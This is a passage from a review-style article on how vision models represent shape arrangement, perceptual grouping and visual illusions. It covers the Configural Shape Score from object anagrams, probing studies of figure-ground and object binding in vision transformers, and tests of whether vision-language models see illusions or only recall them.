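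Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping the lower half leaves a symmetrical object unchanged, and that plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. It is also awkward to count a correct answer against the network, because a bear with its legs on backwards is still more like a bear than like anything else on the list. A model could detect the fault and still answer "bear".

Neither experiment shows that networks cannot learn arrangement. In *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025) trained networks to identify composite letters by either their arrangement or their local features. The networks trained on arrangement did better when the letters were rotated, resized or built from new features, and when both cues were available, networks relied mainly on arrangement. *Deep convolutional neural networks are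 sensitive to face configuration* reports that CNNs trained on faces respond to the placement of the eyes and mouth. It also suggests that object classifiers might not learn anything similar because the positions of a house's windows do little to identify it as a house, whereas the spacing of features helps to tell one face from another.

### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

The wolf and the elephant come from the object-anagram test, which can't be answered correctly from the pieces alone. Doshi and colleagues made the pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. At each step, the generator took two arrangements of the same noisy picture and estimated how to make the first look more like a wolf and the second more like an elephant. The researchers put the second estimate's pieces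 back in their original places, added the two estimates together and used the sum to update the picture. The finished picture showed a wolf, and rearranging its 16 square pieces turned it into an elephant.

The test has nine categories: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. Taking every ordered combination of two different animals gives 9 × 8 = 72 pairs, or 144 pictures. All of them have the same black paint texture on a grey background. The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which the model recognises both animals:

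CSS = (1/N) × Σ 1[ f(x₁) = y₁ and f(x₂) = y₂ ]

Here N is the number of pairs, x₁ and x₂ are the two pictures in a pair, y₁ and y₂ are the animals they show, and f(x) is the model's answer. The bracket equals 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. A model guessing at random would get each picture right with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%.

CSS credits a model only for pairs in which it gets both pictures right. Otherwise, a model could score well without using the arrangement of the pieces. A model that only tallies the pieces would give the same answer to both pictures in a pair, so it could get one picture right in every pair. Its accuracy could reach 50%, far above the 11% expected by chance, but its CSS would be 0.

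Ordinary accuracy therefore only loosely constrains the score. Suppose a model is tested on 100 pairs and is right on 60% of the pictures in each arrangement. If its successes all fall in the same 60 pairs, its CSS is 60%. If no pair contains two errors, the 40 errors in each arrangement affect 80 different pairs, so the model recognises both animals in only 20 pairs and its CSS is 20%. If success on one picture were independent of success on the other, the expected CSS would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

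This test shares a weakness with the cue-conflict test, because for most of the models the score is based only on the ImageNet labels that belong to the permitted categories.

### How 86 models scored

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. These are some of the scores, with the number of complete pairs out of 72 that each implies.

| Model | Training | Complete pairs | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|
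| BagNet-33 (33-pixel squares) | ImageNet labels | 4 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 12 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 (a ViT) | images without labels | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with text | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 (a large ViT) | images with text | 56 | 77.8% |

For comparison, people saw each picture for three quarters of a second, followed by half a second of visual noise, and then chose one of nine icons. The best models approached the human score. With only 72 pairs, small differences between models could easily be due to chance, so the researchers later made 1,440 pairs and retested all the models. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99.

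It is hard to establish why there is a gap between the two ViT-B/16 models, which are almost equally accurate on ImageNet. Doshi and colleagues credit the training objective. DINOv2 trains one network, which sees small crops of an image, to match the output of another that sees much more of it. This rewards the first network for relating a detail to the whole. Captions could have a similar effect, because they describe the whole scene. Masked autoencoders (MAE) learn by filling in missing pixels, which doesn't reward this in the same way, and the researchers judge that this objective isn't enough on its own. But DINOv2 and SigLIP also learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

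Architecture also matters. The position vectors in a standard ViT encode each patch's absolute position, while other versions encode where patches lie relative to one another, which is closer to what "arrangement" means. Among ViT-B/16 models trained on labels, the standard model scored 23.6%, one with relative position embeddings scored 38.9%, and one with rotary embeddings, which make attention depend on the displacement between two patches, scored 51.4%. The rotary model still scored well below SigLIP.

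### Shape bias without configural shape

Three ways of raising shape bias had little or no effect on the CSS: training on stylised images, whose textures no longer indicate the category; adversarial training; and letting only the most active units in each layer pass on their signals. When Doshi and colleagues traced which parts of a picture influenced a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, they often found small, texture-rich fragments rather than the whole object.

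*Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, found a similar result. It compared a network's internal response to a photograph with its response after the photograph was moved, rotated, resized or scrambled. The paper's index is high if the response stays the same under the first three changes, which preserve shape, and differs under scrambling, which destroys it. Stylised training almost quadrupled ResNet-50's shape bias but raised its index only from 0.242 to 0.250. Adversarial training added 0.511 to shape bias and 0.08 to the index. The index is a less direct test than the anagrams, since it also gives a lower score to a network that recognises shapes well but only when they are upright.

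Across the 86 models, shape bias and CSS correlate at 0.64. Squaring this gives 0.41, so either score accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The shape bias in this comparison is a corrected version that addresses the problem of weak models with flattering ratios:

corrected bias = √(shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)) × √(shape answers / all trials)

Two models with the same original shape bias of 0.8 can now get different scores. A model that names the shape in 8% of trials gets √0.8 × √0.08 = 0.25, while one that names it in 80% gets √0.8 × √0.8 = 0.8. Even this version of shape bias, which penalises weak recognition, leaves most of the variation in CSS unexplained.

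The CSS also correlates more strongly than shape bias does with robustness to image noise (0.81 versus 0.62) and with reliance on the foreground object over the background (0.76 versus 0.32). These correlations don't show that using arrangement makes a model robust, because many of the 86 models are different sizes of the same few designs, and a large model with good training may do well on everything.

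### Blocking attention between patches

Patches in a ViT exchange information only through attention, so blocking some connections shows which ones the model needs. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, which divides a picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. They let each patch attend only to patches within one or two steps of it in one condition, and only to patches further away in the other. They restricted one layer at a time and let the extra vector that collects information for the final label attend everywhere.

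Restricting patches to their neighbours greatly reduced the CSS, especially in the middle layers, while restricting them to distant patches changed little. The neighbour-only restriction did less damage in the label-trained ViT-B/16. The researchers also blocked distant connections across runs of layers in four sizes of DINOv2, and blocking them in the middle layers again did the most damage. They infer that early layers process patches fairly locally, middle layers reinterpret them in context and late layers gather the results.

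This experiment provides causal evidence, which correlations between scores can't. But the near-only condition removes about 95% of the connections between patches and the far-only condition about 5%, because each patch in the grid of 256 has at most 12 others within two steps. It therefore isn't surprising that the near-only condition does more harm. Two "far" patches, meaning patches more than two steps apart, may also belong to the same puzzle piece, since each patch is 14 pixels wide and each piece is 64. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs connections beyond the nearest patches, but not that it needs to connect opposite ends of the animal.

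A second analysis also works for CNNs. Doshi and colleagues compared a model's internal responses to pictures that shared all their pieces but showed different animals, and to pictures that showed the same animal in different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, shared pieces made the responses to two pictures more similar. The animal began to affect the responses just past the midpoint, and by the last layers sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces had the larger effect in every layer. A model can't name both animals correctly if its output follows the pieces, so EVA-CLIP's final layers had to show something like this pattern. The point where the change begins is more informative.

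In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) also describe what information the middle layers need. They separated the information about a patch's position from the information about its content and followed both through the network. In models with a high CSS, the positional information kept its geometry into the deeper layers while the content information picked up context from distant patches. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that DINOv2 preserved the two-dimensional grid of positions through all its layers, but in a label-trained ViT the grid had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5. Without information about which patch was above which, a network would have difficulty telling the wolf from the elephant. The grid is still only a plausible cause, because the two models differ in many other ways.

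### Could a model read the seams?

Rearranging the pieces creates new edges where they meet. A model might recognise the elephant from a distinctive bit of contour that crosses a seam, without using the overall arrangement. Cropping introduces another small confound. The pictures are 256 pixels wide, and Doshi and colleagues kept the middle 224, which trims the pieces around the rim. Different pieces lie on the rim in each arrangement, so the two pictures that reach the model don't contain exactly the same pixels.

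Very local detail, at the seams or elsewhere, is evidently not enough for a network like BagNet, which examines an image only in small squares. The versions limited to 9, 17 and 33 pixels recognised both animals in two, one and four of the 72 pairs respectively, when random guessing would give about one. The 33-pixel version's top prediction is still correct for 61% of ImageNet photographs.

BagNet's failure makes a strategy based on tiny details unlikely, but a high CSS doesn't show that a model represents the complete form. The model could be using regions larger than 33 pixels but smaller than the whole picture. A region of 100 pixels can include parts of several pieces, and if these form a wolf's muzzle and ears, a model could recognise the wolf from its head. It would then be using the arrangement of parts, but only within the head.

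### Form in three dimensions

Outlines and puzzle pieces are flat, but objects have depth, which people can infer from shading. Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, rendered 120,000 pictures of 3D models with swapped textures, seen from many angles. Some pictures included shading and the shadows an object casts on itself, and others didn't. People recognised the shapes much better than any of the networks did. The gap was widest when only the outer contour defined the shape, so the networks did benefit from shading.

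Shading helped people mainly with unusual views, where the outline is least informative, but it helped the networks most with typical views. Baker and colleagues conclude that people use shading to infer an object's 3D structure, while networks use it as one more surface feature, like texture. This fits the results, but there are more mundane explanations. People may already recognise typical views so well that shading adds little, and networks may have been trained on too few unusual views for any cue to help.

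With suitable training, a network can reach human accuracy on some 3D tasks. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), people and models had to find the object that didn't match the others. VGGT, a model trained on multiple views of the same scenes, scored 83.0% on a normalised scale, and people scored 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large, VGGT's image encoder, scored 28.5%. DINOv2 models are among the best on the anagrams, so doing well on flat arrangements evidently doesn't give a model a usable grasp of 3D shape.

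### Slanted surfaces and VLMs

Texture can be evidence of shape. Polka dots on a surface that slopes away from the viewer look smaller and more squashed with distance, and people can judge the slope from this alone, though with consistent errors. For regular dots they report only about 56% of the true slant, and they see convex surfaces as steeper than concave ones.

Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, showed VLMs pictures of two dotted surfaces meeting at an angle, like a ridge or a valley, with no shading or silhouette. Six families of open models gave answers that hardly depended on the picture. Most answers clustered on a few values such as 0° and 45°, and median errors were above 40°. The models were right about half the time, which is chance, when asked whether the surfaces formed a ridge or a valley, while people are right about 86% of the time. More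 detailed prompts and labelled examples didn't help, and one model copied −23° from an example in the prompt.

The encoders had captured the slant, however, even though the language models' answers didn't reflect it. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear formula to predict the slant from the vectors that the language model receives. On new pictures, it explained 83% of the variation in slant for Qwen2.5-VL and 89% for two other VLMs, with average errors of 10° to 15°. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 labelled pictures, its average error fell from 48.3° to 4.7° and it distinguished ridges from valleys 96.8% of the time, but its answers still clustered around certain values.

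The untrained VLM may not have used the slant for anything, even though a formula can extract it. The result still matters for interpreting the CSS, because Doshi and colleagues measured the CSS on image encoders and classifiers, not on VLMs that answer in words. PaliGemma, one of the three VLMs that Zhang and colleagues examined this way, has an encoder from the SigLIP family, which scores very well on the anagrams. A VLM might do much better on the anagrams than on the dots, because naming a wolf takes only a word, whereas reporting a slant takes a number on a continuous scale. Only testing the VLM's own answers, rather than its encoder, would show whether it does.

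## Grouping: how fragments become wholes

A model that names the wolf and the elephant in an object anagram may be drawing on what it has learned about those two animals. People can also join scattered fragments into a shape that they have never seen before and couldn't name. Psychologists call this perceptual grouping, and the Gestalt school of the early twentieth century described it with a set of rules. *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) lists seven classic ones. Work on vision models mostly concerns four of them, along with a related process that separates objects from their backgrounds:

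- *Proximity*: elements that lie close together form a group. Six dots spaced as two, two and two look like three pairs.
- *Similarity*: elements that look alike form a group. If the rows of an evenly spaced grid alternate between black and white dots, people see rows, not columns.
- *Continuity*: elements along one smooth curve form a group. People see an X as two crossing lines, although it could equally be two Vs that touch at their points.
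- *Closure*: people bridge gaps so that fragments form a closed shape. Three separate corners can look like a triangle.
- *Figure-ground assignment* settles which side of a border is the object and which is the background. In the well-known picture of a vase between two faces, the same border can belong to either.

Grouping and recognition can each happen without the other. Drivers must separate an obstacle from the road even if they don't know what it is, and BagNet could label a tench without grouping, from small squares that showed an angler's fingers. In people, though, the two affect each other. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (Kim, Reif and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that people more readily see a silhouette as the figure, rather than the background, if it suggests a familiar object. A test of grouping should therefore use shapes that a model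 can't have memorised, or check whether familiarity explains the result.

A test of grouping also has to separate the whole from the local features that accompany it. Fragments that form a triangle have edges pointing in particular directions, cover a particular area, and may share more pixels with a complete triangle than other fragments do. A model could respond to any of these features without joining the fragments. Ideally, an experiment keeps the local features fixed and changes only how they fit together.

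### Three versions of a triangle

Kim and colleagues tested closure with 992 simple pictures of three types. A *complete* triangle has all its sides. An *aligned* triangle has only its three corners, each with short stubs of the sides, so 50% to 95% of each side is missing. A *disordered* triangle has the same corners in the same places, but each corner is rotated so that the stubs no longer point at one another.

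If a network closes the gaps, its internal response to the aligned corners should resemble its response to the complete triangle, and the disordered corners should produce a less similar response. The score is

closure = s(aligned, complete) − s(disordered, complete)

where s is the cosine similarity between two internal responses, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, would give a closure score of 0.2. The complete triangle always had a different rotation and position from the fragments, so the aligned corners had no advantage in pixel overlap.

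For Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet, the score rose steadily as the stubs got longer. The same network showed no closure after training on white noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels, and a weaker effect before training or after training on photographs with random labels. Kim and colleagues conclude that closure need not be innate, because a network can acquire it by learning to categorise natural images. Convolution also seems to help, since in a smaller comparison with three categories, a CNN showed closure but an equally accurate network without local filters did not.

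The steady rise is weaker evidence of closure than it seems. Kim and colleagues treat it as a signature of closure because closure in people also gets stronger as the gaps shrink. But longer stubs also mean that more of the triangle is actually drawn. Turning the corners also makes some stubs point outwards, so the disordered pictures spread over a larger area than the other two types. A network could detect this difference without completing any contour.

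In *Finding Closure*, Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024) noticed that some of the disordered fragments would run off the edge of the original pictures, so they repeated the experiment on a larger canvas with nine CNNs. Five of these, including Inception and VGG-16, showed clear closure. The effect was tiny in AlexNet and DenseNet-121 and absent in ResNet-50 and MobileNet V3. It almost disappeared in every network when they replaced the corners with the notched black discs of the Kanizsa triangle, in which people see a white triangle with no drawn sides.

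This could mean that the networks responded mostly to the visible lines. Zhang and colleagues say their measure may also have been too insensitive to detect a response to the illusory triangle. After a second experiment with a different measure, they identified VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 as the networks that show closure. DenseNet-121 had barely shown it in the first experiment, so whether a network appears to show closure depends a good deal on the measure.

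### Mixed results from sixteen networks

In *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, Biscione and Bowers (2022) adapted a different method from experiments on people. They started with two slightly different pictures and added the same element to both. The added element alone can't distinguish the pictures, but it may combine with each to make two very different wholes. For example, adding the same corner to two different diagonal lines can turn one into a triangle and leave the other as an open shape. People then find the odd picture out faster than before. Biscione and Bowers tested whether the addition also moved the networks' internal responses to the two pictures further apart.

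With simple dot patterns, the supervised CNNs' responses were fairly similar to people's. At the output layer, they responded most strongly to proximity and then to dots falling in a line, the same order as in people. The similarity broke down with more complex shapes. Only three of the 16 networks benefited from added elements on all five sets of pictures where the addition helps people most. Nearly all the networks also benefited on at least one of the five sets where it slows people down most. ViTs were less consistent than CNNs, and most of the self-supervised networks (trained without labels) showed the opposite of the human effect.

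Familiarity didn't explain the successes, because most of the effects survived when the researchers replaced the triangles with unfamiliar shapes. Psychologists generally think that grouping comes before recognition and makes it easier, but in the networks the effect appeared almost only at the output. In the middle layers, the added elements made the pictures harder to tell apart. The effects also shrank and sometimes reversed when Biscione and Bowers switched to cosine similarity, the measure Kim and colleagues had used.

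### Reading figure and ground out of a network

More recent work reports much stronger grouping in self-supervised models. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) looked for grouping in masked autoencoders by reducing their internal activity to a few colours and laying these over the picture. The illusory triangle in a Kanizsa figure took on a different colour from its surroundings when the notched discs lined up, but not when they were misaligned. Dots along a curve had much the same colour as the gaps between them. These results are striking, but they are mostly example pictures from selected parts of the network, so it is hard to know how reliable the effects are.

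The evidence on figure and ground is firmer. Across 1,495 photographs, a single direction in the models' activity clearly separated objects from backgrounds, both in a ViT and in ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, after masked training.

Li and colleagues also ran an odd-one-out test on 32 people and a range of models. Each trial showed a photograph and two scrambled versions that kept its local patterns but not its layout. People saw the three pictures for 800 milliseconds and picked the most different one. The researchers determined each model's choice by comparing its internal responses to the pictures. Masked autoencoders and CLIP did much better than models trained on labels, and some beat the human average. But a model could succeed by detecting that the two scrambled pictures look artificial in the same way, and the researchers describe the test as measuring a precondition for grouping, not grouping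 itself. They also report that when training on labels has damaged performance, letting only the most active units pass on their signals restores it. The same kind of change did little for the Configural Shape Score.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a much more systematic experiment that also reads the answer from internal activity. For each of 25 ViTs, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from a patch's vector whether the patch belongs to the object or the background. They trained the probes only on ordinary photographs with one main object, then applied them unchanged to the same scenes with random textures or colours, and to abstract pictures that isolate one cue at a time. The last column gives the best score from simple rules based on region size or position.

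| Test pictures | Best ViT | Weakest ViT | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 98.2% | 95.8% | 92.4% |
| Same scenes, random textures | 98.6% | 85.8% | 94.4% |
| Surrounded region | 98.6% | 78.7% | 72.1% |
| Convex versus concave region | 73.0% | 55.5% | 55.0% |
| Stripe with parallel edges | 65.2% | 49.8% | 62.7% |
| Symmetrical column | 56.7% | 50.1% | 52.3% |

The best model on random textures, BEiT-3-L, did slightly better on them than on the original photographs (98.1%), so its figure-ground signal can't depend on familiar textures such as fur or brickwork. This doesn't show that the model is sensitive to shape, because a rule that is given the regions and uses only their area scores 94.4%. The abstract pictures are better evidence. Most models strongly favoured a region with background on all sides, even when its shape was random and had no name. They had a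 weaker preference for convex regions, which bulge outwards, and hardly any for symmetrical ones.

A model can have the information even if its preference is weak. Training new probes directly on the convexity pictures raised accuracy for BEiT-3-L from 73.0% to 97.7%. The model evidently represents which side is convex, but doesn't closely link convexity to being the object. The probes can't show whether a model uses any of this information for other tasks, and the study didn't compare the models with people.

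### Which patches belong together?

A probe can also predict whether two patches lie on the same object. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that pretrained ViTs, especially DINOv2, carry this information and acquire it through training. This doesn't show which grouping rule they follow, since patches of the same object usually look alike and lie close together.

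Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, separated continuity from these other cues. Each of their pictures contained two identical blobs, so the probe couldn't use similarity to work out which blob a patch belonged to. The blobs were at most 12 pixels apart, which made proximity less useful. The researchers trained the probe on intact blobs, then tested it on pictures whose patches had been either rotated or shuffled within each blob's area. Both changes break up the outline.

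A masked autoencoder's accuracy fell from 99.0% on intact blobs to 87.3% on the easier of the two scrambled sets. Accuracy for the other six ViTs fell by 6 to 12 percentage points. Guessing would have given about 50%, so continuity helps, but most of the accuracy above chance remains without it. The drop may overstate the role of continuity, because the probe was not trained on scrambled patches.

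The signal also weakens with distance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that a probe is less likely to assign two patches of an object to the same object when they are further apart. The probability falls roughly exponentially with distance, then levels off above zero. This held across DINO and CLIP models, two sets of photographs and three kinds of probe. Binding was weaker on large objects, and it separated two objects of the same class less reliably than objects of different classes. High average accuracy on patch pairs can therefore reflect many short-range links, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the model represents the whole object as a unit.

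### Letting a model fill the gap

Some models are trained to complete pictures, so their output can directly show which shapes they predict. Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, measured this in BEiT, a ViT that predicts hidden patches from a fixed vocabulary of visual elements. They made 10,000 pictures of a dart (a triangle with a notch cut into one side) and hid the notch. BEiT usually filled the notch in, which made a convex triangle, rather than leaving it empty, which would have preserved the dart.

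Arnold and Gröbner then estimated how strongly each attention head (one of a layer's parallel attention computations) pushed the prediction towards either completion. They picked one in the first layer that pushed slightly towards the triangle. When they scaled its output down to 0.3 of its normal strength, BEiT's predictions shifted towards the dart.

The intervention shows that this head influences the completion, but not that it carries a preference for convex shapes. A model that filled the gap with the most common neighbouring colour would also produce a triangle, because two sides of the hidden notch border the black dart, only one borders the white background, and any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. BEiT's preference for convex regions was also modest in the probe experiment, at 63% to 66% for the two versions tested. The tasks differ, so the comparison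 is loose, but it is a reason to take the colour explanation seriously.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, tested local explanations more directly. They hid part of a picture and changed only parts far from the gap. In one display, a masked autoencoder had to restore a missing dot in a symmetrical pattern. When the researchers moved the matching dot on the other side, the restored dot moved with it. When they disrupted the rest of the pattern, the restored dot became fainter. In another display, they rotated distant segments of a contour, and the model completed the hidden segment differently even though the neighbouring segments had not changed. The published results are mainly illustrative examples, but neighbouring colours can't explain them.

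The same study contains a larger behavioural test in which local and global completions differ. One shape was a cross with an arm hidden. Continuing the nearby edge gives a straight side, while making the shape symmetrical adds a fourth arm. Li and colleagues measured the mean squared pixel error between the model's completion and each alternative across 72 versions of the cross. They did the same for a circle with lobes.

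They also changed what the model had learned by further training two copies of the same trained autoencoder, one on 100,000 photographs and the other on "texforms" of those photographs. Texforms keep much of the texture and some coarse form but no recognisable objects. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Shape and model | Error from local completion | Error from global completion |
|---|---|---|
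| Cross, original model | 0.225 | 0.050 |
| Cross, more photographs | 0.269 | 0.073 |
| Cross, texforms | 0.007 | 0.247 |
| Lobed circle, original model | 0.074 | 0.050 |
| Lobed circle, more photographs | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| Lobed circle, texforms | 0.022 | 0.122 |

On the cross, the original model clearly preferred the missing arm, and training on texforms reversed this almost completely. The copy trained on photographs kept the preference, so extra training alone didn't cause the reversal. The global organisation of the training pictures evidently affects how the model completes new ones. However, the researchers trained only one copy of each kind, and they changed the preferences of a trained model instead of watching them develop from the start.

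The original model only slightly preferred the global completion of the lobed circle. It did better on the cross, possibly because a cross is a very common shape. The model may restore the fourth arm because it recognises a plus sign rather than because it applies a general rule about symmetry.

Finally, Li and colleagues switched off attention heads in the decoder, the part of the autoencoder that draws the missing pixels. They ranked the 128 heads by importance on one set of contour pictures, then switched off the top ones on new pictures. Switching off 32 heads raised the error in completing an aligned contour from 0.056 to 0.081, about the same as the error for a misaligned contour with every head working. None of the 16 most important heads for this task were among the top 16 for completing the outline of a Kanizsa square. This is evidence against a single grouping module that applies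 to every kind of fragment.

### Is attention a form of grouping?

Some researchers claim more broadly that attention in a ViT is itself a grouping process, as in the title of Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention*. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, apply a similar idea to VLMs. They decoded each patch in LLaVA-1.5's image encoder into the word it most resembled. Words for local properties, such as "fur", became more common up to about the middle layers. In later layers, object names such as "bear" replaced them. They suggest, explicitly by analogy, that attention links patches by similarity and proximity, and that prior knowledge then fills the gaps, as in closure.

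The word maps are equally consistent with this description and with ordinary recognition. A model would produce the same sequence of words if it had learned that fur near a snout usually means "bear". The experiment couldn't show whether attention follows similarity, proximity or object identity, because the three nearly always occur together in the everyday photographs it used.

The mathematics doesn't settle the matter either. For patches with vectors xᵢ and xⱼ, the attention score is

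score(i, j) = (W_q xᵢ) · (W_k xⱼ) / √d

where W_q and W_k are matrices that the model learns and d is the length of the vectors they produce. The model then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The dot product does measure a kind of similarity, but only after the two matrices have transformed the patches. Depending on what the matrices have learned, a patch of fur may give most weight to other fur or to a patch that looks nothing like it. Proximity has an effect only through the information about position. Attention also needn't be mutual, whereas if one patch belongs with another, the reverse is true as well. And because the weights always add up to 1, every patch attends to something, even in an image that contains nothing to group.

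*Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) analysed the product of the query and key matrices in trained models. In many ViTs, the early layers attend more to similar patches, but the paper points out that attending to dissimilar patches can also be useful because it provides context. Attention can therefore learn to group by similarity, but its definition doesn't require it to. *Perceptual Group Tokenizer* (2023) presents a model built entirely from explicit grouping steps and shows that self-attention could emerge as a special case of its grouping operation. This makes the two operations mathematically close, but it doesn't establish what an ordinary trained ViT does.

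Better evidence would show attention following a grouping cue while the appearance and distance of the patches stay the same. Tartaglini and Lepori showed this for continuity. They slid one patch of a blob's outline in and out of alignment and measured how much attention it received from its neighbours. As a control, they rotated the patch, which kept its pixels but broke the curve. Some heads, mostly in the first four layers, attended far more strongly when the curve was continuous. These were largely the same heads for blobs, open curves and objects from ImageNet, with an average correlation of 0.66. Attention maps without such a control are much weaker evidence. For example, Li, Lin and colleagues found a head that links aligned pieces of a line, but they note that the head might only be responding to the pieces' shared orientation.

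The heads should also affect grouping. When Tartaglini and Lepori replaced the outputs of the five most continuity-sensitive heads with their averages, the same-object probe usually lost more accuracy on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. In at least one layer of each model, this difference was typically larger than when they did the same to random sets of heads. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because they looked for the layer with the clearest effect. They call it "somewhat preliminary".

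*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of whether attention is the same thing as grouping. If it were, every ViT should group well and CNNs should not. In the study, 72 students judged whether two dots on a photograph of a natural scene lay on the same object, and they were right 90% of the time. The researchers then trained a small network to make the same judgement from a model's patch vectors, and tested it on the same 1,020 combinations of picture and dots.

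| Model | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT | images without labels | 91.9% |
| Masked autoencoder ViT | images without labels | 80.7% |
| ViT, larger labelled set | labels | 72.2% |
| ViT, ImageNet only | labels | 70.6% |
| ConvNeXt (a CNN) | copied from a DINOv3 ViT | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXt, larger labelled set | labels | 67.4% |

Attention is not sufficient, since ViTs of the same size differ by more than 20 points depending on their training. It doesn't seem necessary at inference either, because a CNN can reach 86.7%. But that CNN learned by imitating a model with attention, so attention may still have been needed to discover the features. The masked ConvNeXt in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* makes this less likely, at least for separating figure from ground.

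None of these experiments directly sets similarity against proximity. Psychologists do this by stretching a grid of dots until people stop seeing rows of the same colour and start seeing columns of close neighbours. If attention groups by these two rules, its weights should shift from linking dots within rows to linking dots within columns as the grid stretches. Altering the heads responsible should also change the spacing at which the model's output switches from rows to columns.

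## Visual illusions: seeing or remembering

A visual illusion is a lasting mismatch between how a figure looks and its actual measurements. The Müller-Lyer figure, for example, has two equal lines with V-shaped fins at their ends. On one line the fins fold back like arrowheads, and on the other they spread outwards, which makes that line look longer. It still looks longer after the viewer measures both lines. Because knowing the truth doesn't remove the effect, psychologists treat it as evidence about vision and not just about judgement. The parts of a figure that cause the illusion, here the fins, are called inducing elements.

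A VLM that has the same illusions as people might process shape in a similar way. But researchers usually test a VLM on illusions by asking it a question, and the textbook answer was probably in its training data.

### Why famous figures are poor tests

A model may name the "longer" Müller-Lyer line because its processing represents that line as longer, or because it recognises the figure and repeats what people report. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) exposed this problem by altering ten well-known figures so that they were no longer illusions. One picture had fins on lines of obviously different lengths, and another replaced the ambiguous duck-rabbit with an ordinary duck. Ullman calls these pictures illusion-illusions because models, but not people, mistake them for illusions.

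GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, the leading models in the test, did well on the real illusions but also treated most of the altered pictures as illusions. When the prompt began with "In the following visual illusion", they treated nearly all of the altered pictures that way. They also reported illusions in some of the plain pictures Ullman included to check basic competence. *IllusionBench+* (2025) gives a typical example. Shown two arcs of different sizes, GPT-4o named the Jastrow illusion and said the arcs were the same size. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) applies Ullman's logic to text, using questions that look like riddles but aren't.

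Ullman scored only the answers and tested no people. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) corrected both weaknesses in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, and asked separately how a figure looks and what its actual measurements are. In the Ebbinghaus figure, for instance, two equal red circles look unequal because small circles surround one and large circles surround the other. The researchers asked which red circle *is* bigger and which *appears* bigger. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of 28 genuine illusions (75.0%), compared with 62.5% for people.

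The next test used fake versions of those 21 figures, in which the circle that looked bigger really was bigger. People got every fake figure right, but GPT-4o got only three (14.3%). In 17 of the 18 it got wrong, it correctly said which circle looked bigger and then wrongly said that the two were equal. So GPT-4o can't have done well on the genuine figures by measuring them. But it got only 11 of the 21 right even without the inducing elements, so part of its difficulty was unrelated to illusions. Claude 3.5 did almost as badly without the inducing elements as with them.

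Even a large benchmark can have this problem. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced VIA-Bench, a set of 1,004 multiple-choice questions about illusions and about anomalies such as a six-fingered hand. People averaged 93.3%, and the best of more than 20 models, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 69.2%. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, which averages two scores: one uses a fixed rule to extract answers, and the other uses a second language model to judge them. On motion illusions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.9% with the rule and 99.4% with the second model. Using only the second model's judgments would raise Gemini 3 Pro's overall average to 73.7%.

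VIA-Bench also tested GPT-4 Turbo without the pictures. It still answered 88.0% of the motion questions correctly, presumably because a still image never really moves. It scored 61.1% on geometric illusions, where chance is about 30%, but only 2.9% on anomalies, where the usual answer is wrong. Asking models to reason step by step did not clearly help. The benchmark documents a large gap between models and people, but it has no matched pictures that could show what causes the gap. It also includes pictures with hidden shapes, which people also call illusions but which test something else.

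### Which controls help

Researchers now use three main controls:

- *New drawings* vary the colours, sizes and positions, so a model can't rely on having stored that exact picture. It may still recognise the type of figure.
- *Reversed inducing elements* move the illusion to the other side. If the fins swap places, the other line should look longer, so a model that always names the top line gives itself away.
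- *Removing the inducing elements* leaves only the two lines. If the model still gives the illusion answer, the fins can't be the cause. These plain pictures also show whether it can compare the lines at all.

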